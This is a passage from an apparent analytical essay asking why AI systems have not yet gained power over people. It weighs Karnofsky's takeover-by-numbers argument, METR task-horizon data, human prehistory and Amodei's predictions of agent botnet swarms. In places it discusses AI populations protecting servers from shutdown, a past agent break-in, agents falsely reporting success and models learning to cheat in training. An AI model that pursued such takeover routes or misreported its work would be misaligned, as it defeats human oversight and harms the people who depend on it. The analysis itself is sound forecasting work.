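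By contrast, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* predicts that AI will change the world through a mass of mediocre or specialised thinking before any system is broadly better than human experts. The prediction rests on an estimate that if a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time were used to train a model for a year, the same chips could then run about 500,000 streams of it, each writing 50 tokens a second. The author acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes numbers and speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. Otherwise, the author writes, people might dominate AI research until AIs finally "get it", and AIs would then take over by a huge margin.

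### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The best-known account of what large numbers of AIs could do once they pass the threshold is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and is married to the president of Anthropic. Other writers had argued that a superintelligent system could defeat humanity by inventing weapons or manipulating people. Karnofsky found that plausible but thought superintelligence unnecessary, because a very large number of AIs no cleverer than people would be enough.

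He begins by assuming one AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task a human can, including anything a person could do working remotely at a computer. He supposes that it arrives around 2036 and picks its computing needs from within the range in a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the system takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, so the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

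Karnofsky expects the number to grow from there. The copies could do paid work and use the money to rent more hardware. They could also research ways to run models on less computing power, which would allow more copies. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs with an economy at least as big as the human one. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He argues that we would worry about those people even though they could never come here.

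Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and he leaves their reasons for doing so to later posts. He uses this assumption to answer the objection that rival companies' systems would keep each other in check, because if AIs everywhere are on the same side, only their total numbers and resources matter. He accepts that people could try to switch off the servers, but he expects such a large population of AIs to find a way to protect some of the servers.

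Karnofsky's argument, like Amodei's "country of geniuses", assumes human-level ability. The weakness of today's chatbots neither refutes nor supports it, because it makes no claim about systems below that level. In a 2023 interview, published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he raised the level to AIs as capable as the most capable humans. The argument is much more convincing with 300 million AIs that match the best people alive than with 300 million that match an average remote worker.

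The population would also depend on when general competence arrived. Karnofsky notes that a later arrival would make it larger, because developers would have more computing power by then. An earlier arrival would therefore make it smaller. If a model with general competence appeared today and needed about as many tokens per task as GPT-5, OpenAI would have between several million and a few tens of millions of workers by Epoch AI's method. That would be an enormous workforce, but much smaller than the population Karnofsky described.

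### The cost of running a human-level system

Karnofsky's calculation assumes that a system takes a lot of computing power to train but little to run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, questions the second assumption. When each copy thinks for longer, the same chips can run fewer copies, as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI showed. If every copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million.

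If the first human-level systems also cost more than the people they could replace, their developer could not use profits from the first copies to pay for more, and the growth in AI population that Karnofsky describes would stall at the start. Forethought sees a benefit in this, because researchers could study such systems and show them to political leaders before the systems had transformed anything. Forethought's essay uses the rule of thumb that a hundredfold increase in running costs improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in training. It also notes that many techniques for using extra computing stop helping beyond some point.

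A discussion under *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* contains a reply to this objection. One commenter argued that longer thinking can improve a model's abilities, so the future might not consist of lots of mediocre thinking. The author replied that a system that takes far more steps than a skilled person would need is still doing lots of mediocre thinking, and may only look like a single clever system from outside. The commenter had already conceded part of this, noting that developers often run a whole task many times and keep the best attempt. Developers therefore spend some of the extra computing on running many copies. The cost objection counts a system that makes a hundred attempts at a task as one worker, although it has used a hundred copies.

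The reply is right about where the computing goes, but it doesn't restore Karnofsky's population of 300 million. If it takes a hundred attempts to do what one reliable employee does, the developer has the equivalent of 3 million employees. But a developer that can use extra computing to make its systems more reliable can reach human level earlier, though with a small workforce. Other people would have a better chance of noticing and reacting to that than to 300 million workers who all started in the same week.

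### Errors that compound over a long task

Karnofsky's argument covers what might happen above the threshold but not why there should be one. One explanation is that errors compound, which is why the weaker model failed the 28-step job earlier. If any mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job 37% of the time. One that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it 90% of the time. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but a business could leave only the second to work alone.

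| Chance of getting each step right | Success on a 100-step job | Success on a 1,000-step job | Length of job finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 steps |

Each tenfold cut in an agent's error rate at each step makes the job it can manage ten times longer. On a job of 1,000 steps, an agent goes from almost never succeeding to nearly always succeeding as that rate falls a hundredfold, so there is a threshold, though a wide one. Recent measurements show that the length of job models can manage doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, a hundredfold increase would take a little over two years. During that time, people would see agents often fail at such jobs and sometimes succeed, and would have long enough to adjust.

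The calculation assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. People often make mistakes at work and still finish projects that last for years, because they notice most of them. If an agent that goes wrong on 1% of steps catches nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success on the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90% even though its first attempts are no better. An agent that repaired every mistake could keep going indefinitely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

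Real failures are less random than this model implies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused all the failures, most tasks of that length would give mixed results. The tasks that GPT-5 always fails seem to contain something it can't do at all. Doing the ordinary steps more reliably, or making a thousand more attempts, probably wouldn't help with those tasks.

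### Cumulative learning in apes and people

The other proposed mechanism comes from human evolution. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum discussion, begins by noting that the usual comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't rule over leopards, which sometimes kill them. The person who started the discussion knew of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it, and suggested that humans differ in kind from all other animals.

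Several participants thought the difference was that humans accumulate knowledge across generations. One summarised Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that people owe their position more to learning from one another than to raw problem-solving. Chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory. Most modern adults would soon die if left in their ancestors' environment with nobody to teach them, and Henrich describes something similar happening to European explorers.

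Arithmetic shows why even a large population of apes might never have accumulated many techniques. Suppose each generation of a group invents one useful technique and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If the share is half, the group's stock of techniques levels off at two. At 90% it levels off at ten, and at 99% at a hundred. If the group loses nothing, the stock grows without limit. A group with ten times as many members might invent ten techniques in each generation, but if it still loses half of what it knows, its stock will level off at twenty and stay there even over a million years. On this account, chimpanzees teach one another some things but lose too much of what they know to build up a large stock.

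Numbers can also affect how much a group remembers. Henrich describes isolated peoples who lost the ability to make boats, among other things, once their population fell below a critical size. The threshold may therefore lie partly in the size of the group, which weakens the claim that each member must first reach some level of ability. (How long *Homo sapiens* took to become dominant, even with this advantage, is a separate matter.)

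Language models start with a large share of humanity's accumulated knowledge because they learn from its writing, but they mostly lack a way to add to it as they work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is the best-known advocate of the view that this is the missing ability. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools to help produce his show. He argues that large companies haven't rebuilt their work around the models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because their management is stodgy.

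In December of that year, Patel (2025) turned this into a dilemma. AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Either models will soon learn on the job on their own, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, which means that artificial general intelligence is not close.

The dilemma is probably too sharp, because copies can already pass on some of what they learn through notes or later training, and human culture also depends heavily on writing things down. An employer could measure whether notes are a good enough substitute by comparing an agent's hundredth day in a job with its first. A new human employee usually improves a great deal in that time. If agents came to improve as much and could pass the improvement on to every other copy, they would have the ability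 Patel says they lack, whatever the mechanism.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of how close models are to doing long tasks alone. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time skilled people needed for it. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than the person.

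| Model | Reported | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| Latest models, including GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from a press account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. The rows aren't strictly comparable because METR has changed its tasks over time. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

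Those margins are wide. METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and attributes much of the uncertainty to its tasks, of which there were only about 230, none longer than 30 hours. A critic's post, *How to game the METR plot*, shows that a few tasks can matter a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours but failed every two-to-four-hour task, so the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes.

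By February 2026 METR (2026) was describing its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Since May METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, which is why the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from those longer tasks.

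Someone still has to check the work of an agent that succeeds half the time, so the horizon at 80% success is a better measure of its ability to work alone. If errors compounded, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the actual gap is uncertain. METR found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would make the gap smaller. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by an outside critic, argues that METR's 80% horizons are instead too long by an order of magnitude, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones shorten the horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, since that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The measurements are therefore weakest at the levels of reliability where a threshold is most likely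 to lie.

They also leave out most of what general competence means. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the results. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, because they start with no knowledge of the project. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The November update added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

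### How often OpenAI's agents need help

OpenAI has published figures from its own work, which is messier than METR's tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

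A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

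The success rate also falls more slowly than simple compounding would predict. If each hour of work carried a constant risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%, but the observed rate is 35%. Agents may be repairing some of their mistakes, or researchers may be delegating only the long tasks that look easy. Either way, longer tasks are less of an obstacle than the 99%-per-step example implies.

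Agents' success on the longer tasks is rising fast, but from a low level. The odds of success grew about 3.6 times in seven months, and at that rate agents would succeed alone on 90% of these tasks in roughly another fifteen months. That estimate extrapolates from two points, and Ramez Naam would object to it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks on real work than benchmark trends suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those trends would predict.

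TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. An agent that stops to ask for help takes a few minutes of its supervisor's time, while one that wrongly reports success forces the supervisor to check everything. Such mistakes could keep people involved long after the reported success rate looks high enough to leave agents alone.

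### Whether the threshold keeps moving

Critics of the threshold view can point out that its defenders always seem to place the threshold just beyond current models. At the start of 2025, the best systems could do tasks that take people about an hour, and a defender could reasonably have said that a system able to do a full day's work would cross the threshold. Models now complete software tasks that take people a week, yet they still have almost no independent power. A defender who now says that those tasks were too neatly defined, or that systems must also learn on the job, appears to be changing the conditions after the fact.

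The charge is fair against anyone who says only that AI is "not yet general enough", because that statement fits any outcome short of a takeover. It is unfair to people who named a specific condition in advance. Karnofsky named his in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and no system yet does everything a remote worker can. Patel named his in June 2025, and models still mostly don't learn on the job. The complaint that the test tasks are too tidy also dates from the first measurements, since METR's original paper on time horizons reported that agents did worse on messier tasks.

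A model could pass a threshold in software and gain almost no power because its other skills lag behind. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A business that runs without people must negotiate, judge whom to trust and remember last year's mistakes, as well as write code, and it will fail at whichever of these its agents do worst. If the time horizon for the weakest necessary skill is a hundred times shorter than the one for software and grows at the same pace, it will take more than two years to reach today's software level. Defenders of the threshold view can fairly use this to explain why the ability to do week-long programming tasks changed little, but only if they list the other necessary skills before models acquire them.

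A threshold claim worth testing must also predict a jump. For example, it might predict that AI-run businesses will multiply within two years once a model completes nine in ten month-long remote jobs without help, for less than a person's wage, while a model that completes half of those jobs will produce almost none. If the number of businesses instead grew in rough proportion to each improvement, the evidence would favour simple multiplication.

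Small experiments of this kind have begun. Wiblin (2026) describes simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. The shop is the better test of a threshold, because its accounts show whether it would be worth copying. If an AI-run shop made steady profits for a year with nobody stepping in, and the owner could open a thousand more that did equally well, then on the threshold view such shops should spread rapidly. If a thousand shops then stayed under their owners' control and nothing else changed, defenders of the view would have to attribute the AI's lack of power to how little time had passed or to who owned the shops.

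## The view that it is too early to tell

Even a system with all the ability it needed would take some time to gather power, and AI systems have had little time so far. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to Anthropic's history of its own work, from 2023 to 2025 chatbots wrote short pieces of code that staff copied into their editors by hand, and coding agents arrived only in 2025. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei likewise writes that it was after 2024 that AI systems became able to do tasks that take people several hours. So chatbots have been in mass use for about four years, and agents that can work for hours have existed for less than two. On the too-early view, nobody should have expected dominance in that time, so its absence is very weak evidence about what the systems could eventually do.

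One objection is that fast and numerous minds should need less time. If Epoch AI's median is right, OpenAI's systems alone did some 7 million working years of labour in one calendar year. But nearly all of that labour went into answering users' requests, mostly in sessions lasting minutes, and developers usually replace a model within a year or so. Hardly any of it went into building up something that a system could keep. Even the break-in at Hugging Face was short. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July 2026 and had publicly admitted its part by 21 July.

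### The long delay in human history

Humans are usually cited as evidence that a better mind brings power, but they took a very long time to gain that power. The oldest known skeletons of *Homo sapiens* come from Africa and are 200,000 to 300,000 years old. Everyone lived by hunting and gathering until about 12,000 years ago. The first settled villages appeared in western Asia about a thousand years later, soon followed by farming. If the species is 300,000 years old, people have farmed for only the last 4% of its existence.

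In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2013) asked why villages, towns and cities are only about 10,000 years old if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago. He called this the sapient paradox.

The paradox depends on the claim that human brains were ready long before cities and writing appeared. Renfrew (2006), in *Becoming Human*, based his argument for this on language. Modern humans left Africa some 60,000 years ago and split into groups that lost contact with one another. Their descendants in Asia, Australia, Europe and the Americas all have the same capacity for language, so their common ancestors must have had it before the split. Renfrew thought that a child born today differs very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago. If so, genes don't explain why only the modern child grows up among cities and writing.

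How long the delay was depends on which effect one counts.

| Effect | Approximate date | Delay, if the species appeared 300,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| New techniques begin to accumulate steadily in Africa | 100,000 years ago | 200,000 years |
| The main spread beyond Africa begins | 60,000 to 70,000 years ago | 230,000 to 240,000 years |
| The last rival human species die out | 40,000 years ago | 260,000 years |
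| First villages, then farming | 11,000 years ago | 289,000 years |
| First cities | 6,000 years ago | 294,000 years |

The first and third dates come from *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, which describes modern humans driving every other kind of human they met to extinction. This is the closest known precedent for one kind of mind gaining dominance over another. It happened well before farming began and took about 30,000 years.

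### Why it took so long

Renfrew's own explanation is that people think with the things around them. Settled life gave them houses, fields and herds, and with these came new ideas about owning, storing and inheriting. People had to feel one object balance another in their hands before anyone could devise standard weights, and trade by weight helped lead to coins. On this account, each step needed the objects and habits that earlier steps had produced, so people couldn't skip steps just by being intelligent.

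A simpler explanation is the climate. Donald (2009), in *The sapient paradox*, a review of a collection that Renfrew co-edited, notes that the last Ice Age effectively prevented farming until about 12,000 years ago, and that people took it up quickly afterwards. People in several regions out of contact with one another began to farm within some thousands of years of the thaw, after nearly 300,000 years in which nobody had, which is hard to explain without a common cause. But the climate was also warm about 125,000 years ago, when modern humans already lived in Africa, and they didn't farm then, so warmth may have been necessary but not enough.

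Other researchers emphasize social life. *Expanding the causal menu* (Planer and Pain, 2024) surveys some models that link complex culture to the number of people who learn from one another, and others that link it to migration and ties between bands. These models fit the cases mentioned earlier of small, isolated groups that lost techniques.

A genetic explanation would also remove the paradox. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* cites Richard Klein's proposal that a single genetic change gave people their modern ability to adapt, and discusses whether such changes caused cultural innovation or resulted from it. Khan (2009), in *Colin Renfrew as a vector for misinformation*, attacked Renfrew's premise that human genes have barely changed for 50,000 years or more. Khan has a point, since selection continued after people left Africa. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult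 spread after people began to keep cattle. But to explain farming on several continents, a late change in the brain would have had to arise separately on each one or spread between peoples who had lost contact. Klein's change could have come before people left Africa, but then it would leave most of the wait for farming unexplained.

Part of the gap may come from missing evidence. Archaeologists long dated modern behaviour to the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Europe about 42,000 years ago, partly because, according to *What made us "hunter-gatherers of words"*, they had first found cave paintings and ornaments there. Later finds in Africa are much older, including pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa with patterns engraved 70,000 to 80,000 years ago. *Neuroimaging supports the representational nature of the earliest human engravings* reports no consensus on when, or in which human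 ancestors, symbolic behaviour began. Wood, hides and stories leave few traces, so the earliest surviving example of a skill is probably later than its first use.

Donald takes this seriously enough to suggest that there may have been no delay. People built boats, painted and navigated during the supposed delay, so one could date the great change from then. He still concludes that change sped up dramatically about 10,000 years ago and that no known change in the brain explains it. That seems right. New finds could show that people did more in the early period than we thought, but they are very unlikely to include a city from 100,000 years ago.

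Planer and Pain use the example of a match and a fire. A fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, but the oxygen was already there, so striking the match explains why the fire started when it did. In Renfrew's account, the modern brain is like the oxygen, and the thaw, the villages or the larger networks are like the match. Time alone doesn't cause the change in such an explanation, so anyone who says that not enough time has passed for AI needs to explain what has to happen in the meantime.

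### Whether the human delay applies to software

The human delay of about 290,000 years can't be converted into a usable figure for software, because it isn't clear which unit to use. The delay lasted about 11,600 human generations of 25 years each. If each new model from a developer counts as a generation and one appears every six months, the equivalent wait is 5,800 years. If the delay is measured in thinking time instead, a copy that thinks six times as fast as a person would need about 48,000 years, while a mind sped up a millionfold, like Vinge's prisoner, would need about fifteen weeks.

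On Renfrew's account, people spent the wait producing the things that made their minds powerful, such as property, money and writing. Those things now exist, and an AI agent can use them on its first day, for example by renting a server with a payment card. This suggests a far shorter delay for AI. On the other hand, people already own every machine an AI system could use, whereas nobody owned the tools and institutions that early humans had yet to invent.

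Even human populations with equal mental ability differed greatly in how long they took to produce large effects. Descendants of the same migrants were farming in western Asia 11,000 years ago and still living by hunting and gathering in Australia in modern times. Since a population can have the mental ability for enormous effects and go a very long time without producing them, the fact that AI has not yet had such effects is a poor argument that it lacks the ability. The human precedent does not show that today's systems have it.

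### The electric motor

The delay in productivity gains from electrification is more recent, easier to date, and happened in an economy more like ours. The economic historian Paul David made it well known in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and reached half only around 1920. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

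Griffith's blog post about AI, *Why Isn't Everything Different Yet?*, explains why factory owners were slow to redesign their factories for electricity. They first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shaft, belts and machines. This was sensible, because they had already paid for a building laid out around the shaft and for workers who knew the machines. Firms took about thirty years to design factories in which each machine had its own motor. Griffith counts forty months so far for AI, and thinks it is changing the economy five to ten times as fast as past technologies did.

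Griffith doesn't say how he measured that speed. Taken literally, it means that thirty years of change would take three to six years at five to ten times the pace, so the equivalent of the redesigned factory should appear between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. If firms still look much the same in 2029, either his multiple or the comparison with motors was wrong.

The motor's effects were delayed because people were slow to reorganise their work around it, and the same slowness probably explains much of why AI has changed firms so little. It would also delay dominance if AI systems gained power by taking over more and more of the work that people hand them. But an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to wait for people to reorganise their work. The thirty years are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a peaceful transfer of work might take, but a poor guide to how long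 people would have if agents took control by force or fraud.

### What the absence of dominance rules out

Suppose three hypotheses about AI start out equally likely:

- *Enough already*: present ability, with speed and copies, is enough for dominance, and would probably have produced it by now.
- *Threshold*: the systems haven't reached the necessary level of general competence.
- *Too early*: not enough time has passed for systems to turn their ability into power.

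Each gives a different probability of seeing no dominance today. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Probability it gives to no dominance today | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough already | 33.3% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Threshold | 33.3% | 95% | 48.7% |
| Too early | 33.3% | 95% | 48.7% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. Each entry is the hypothesis's starting probability times the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by 0.65, the sum of the three products. For "enough already", that is 0.333 × 0.05 / 0.65, or about 3%.

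The absence of a takeover so far counts heavily against the claim that present systems are already sufficient for dominance and would achieve it quickly. It doesn't help decide between the threshold view and the too-early view, because both predicted it equally well. Someone who began by thinking the threshold view twice as likely as the too-early view should still think so, however many more days pass without a takeover, as long as both views keep predicting this equally well.

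The result for "enough already" depends on the 5% chance that sufficient systems would not have shown their power yet. If that chance were 50%, the hypothesis would have a final probability of about 21%. As the chance rises, "enough already" turns into the too-early view. People who dismiss the danger because nothing has happened are in effect assuming that a system able to take over would do so within about four years of ChatGPT's release, and they seldom defend that assumption.

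Separating the threshold view from the too-early view requires a case where time passes but ability stays the same. AI as a whole isn't such a case, because new models keep arriving. A model whose weights anyone can download comes closer, because its ability is roughly fixed and its maker can't recall it. If such a model had the ability and lacked only time, its copies should gain more money or machines of their own each year. On the threshold view, they should gain next to nothing however long they run. Suppose the chance that they gain nothing in three years is 95% on the threshold view and 50% on the too-early view (both figures are again invented). If the two views started out equally likely, three years without gains would raise the threshold view to about 66% and lower the too-early view to about 34%.

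The test is imperfect because people keep making old models more capable by building better tools around them, and defenders also improve. Still, one could watch the outcome, and it would support the too-early view if that view were true.

### Predictions with dates

People can say in any year that it is too early to tell, and they can't be shown wrong unless they give dates. Dario Amodei has given several, the most specific in an essay of 12 September 2026, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely), as Tom's Hardware quotes him in *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. He thought the swarm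 might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

Amodei had in mind a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The longer passages in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* show that he meant agents that are more capable but similarly misaligned, meaning about as prone to pursue aims their makers never gave them. The prediction is about what a swarm could do, so a summer without such an attack in 2027 wouldn't refute it. Someone would have to test the ability directly, for instance by releasing the newest agents on a large simulated network with realistic defenders. If the agents came nowhere near controlling the network in September 2027, he would have been wrong about the date.

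A persistent botnet would also count as independent power, since the machines' owners couldn't easily get them back. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) interviewed security specialists who disagreed about whether the scenario is plausible. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

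Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs its operator little, because the hijacked devices do simple work. A swarm of agents needs a model and the computing power to run it. If the model is commercial, its provider can see the activity and cut it off, and if it is freely available, somebody has to pay for the chips. Hijacked home routers and cameras can't run a large language model, so to persist, a swarm would have to hold on to data-centre machines, whose owners would notice the loss. Lee's argument seems stronger against lasting control than against damage. Agents could do great harm in a week and still lose every machine the week after, which would leave them with no power.

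People will also have to judge such a prediction carefully when the time comes. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. The FAA traced its failure to a router installation, JPMorgan reported a software bug and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. IBTimes UK found no evidence from officials or the companies that malicious AI was involved.

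Some older predictions have already come due.

| Made | Prediction | Due | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Passed without it; he also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030 |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Missed across the industry |
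| January 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI perhaps only one to two years away | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Amodei: a swarm capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |

Both of Amodei's predictions that have come due were too early, though the one about code was close. In June 2026 he wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, about four years after it could barely write a line. He was right about the direction but expected the change to come faster and spread more widely than it did. It seems reasonable to assume that his other dates are also somewhat early, so the kind of swarm he fears might arrive in 2028 rather than 2027, although two cases are weak evidence for correcting anyone's forecasts.

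The January 2026 prediction bears most directly on dominance. Amodei imagined his "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027 with 50 million inhabitants, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that, if the country chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He allowed that powerful AI might be considerably further away than one to two years, so the prediction can't strictly fail. His October 2024 essay gave 2026 as the earliest date, and by January 2026 he had changed it to 2027. We learn little from an earliest date that is postponed by about a year every year. We would learn more from a latest date, such as a year by which he would admit that something in his picture was mistaken.

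Forecasts of catastrophe are harder still to score. Tom's Hardware quotes the AI researcher Evan Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If people are still here in 2036, that will barely count against him. Someone who had said 10% gave survival a 90% chance, and someone who had said 1% gave it 99%, so by Bayes' rule survival would shift the odds between them by only about a tenth. Forecasts about intermediate steps are far more useful, because they can be checked sooner and the events happen often enough to count. One could track, for example, how long the agents in each new break-in keep their access before the owners remove them. If the too-early view is right, that time should grow from year to year. If it is still a few days in 2029, with agents much more capable than today's, the too-early view will be less convincing.

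## The view that people hold the power, whatever the systems can do

Many people think AI systems lack power because people own the machines, hold the legal rights to money and property, and train the models to do as they are told. If so, waiting longer will change little. The absence of dominance is also then poor evidence about what the systems can do, just as a bank clerk who has never tried to open the vault may still be able to.

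This view claims that human control is enough to explain why today's systems have no power and, more ambitiously, that the same control would hold against much more capable systems. The evidence for the first claim is good, but people often present it as if it also supported the second.

### Machines, law and users

Every copy runs on a computer whose owner can switch it off, but the owner has to know where the copy is running. That is easy in a company's own data centre and harder once an agent has reached other people's machines. Karnofsky expects a large enough population of AIs to find ways to protect some servers.

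The law also keeps ownership with people. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company, can own property or be a party to a contract. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms, but the parties are the people or companies that used the programs. The federal E-Sign Act likewise requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled about fares.

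These rules limit what an AI system can own more than what it can control. A person could set up a company and instruct its managers to do whatever the system recommends. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might even allow such a company to continue with no human owner, though other lawyers dispute this. A program can also hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency account, which lets it move the money whether or not it legally owns it. So the law is a real obstacle to an AI system that acts openly, but a much smaller one to a system that would break it or has a willing human partner.

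Users are another barrier to dominance, because they divide the systems' work among millions of unrelated purposes. One copy drafts a landlord's letter while another drafts the tenant's reply. Even if OpenAI's systems do the work of 7 million people, each copy takes orders from a different user. The developer could in principle direct all the copies to one purpose, so it is much better placed than any copy to turn their numbers into power.

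### Obedience as a product of training

Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that could plan a fraud will normally do ordinary tasks such as answering e-mail. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks (called environments) and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If an environment lets the model score without doing the work, the model can learn to cheat.

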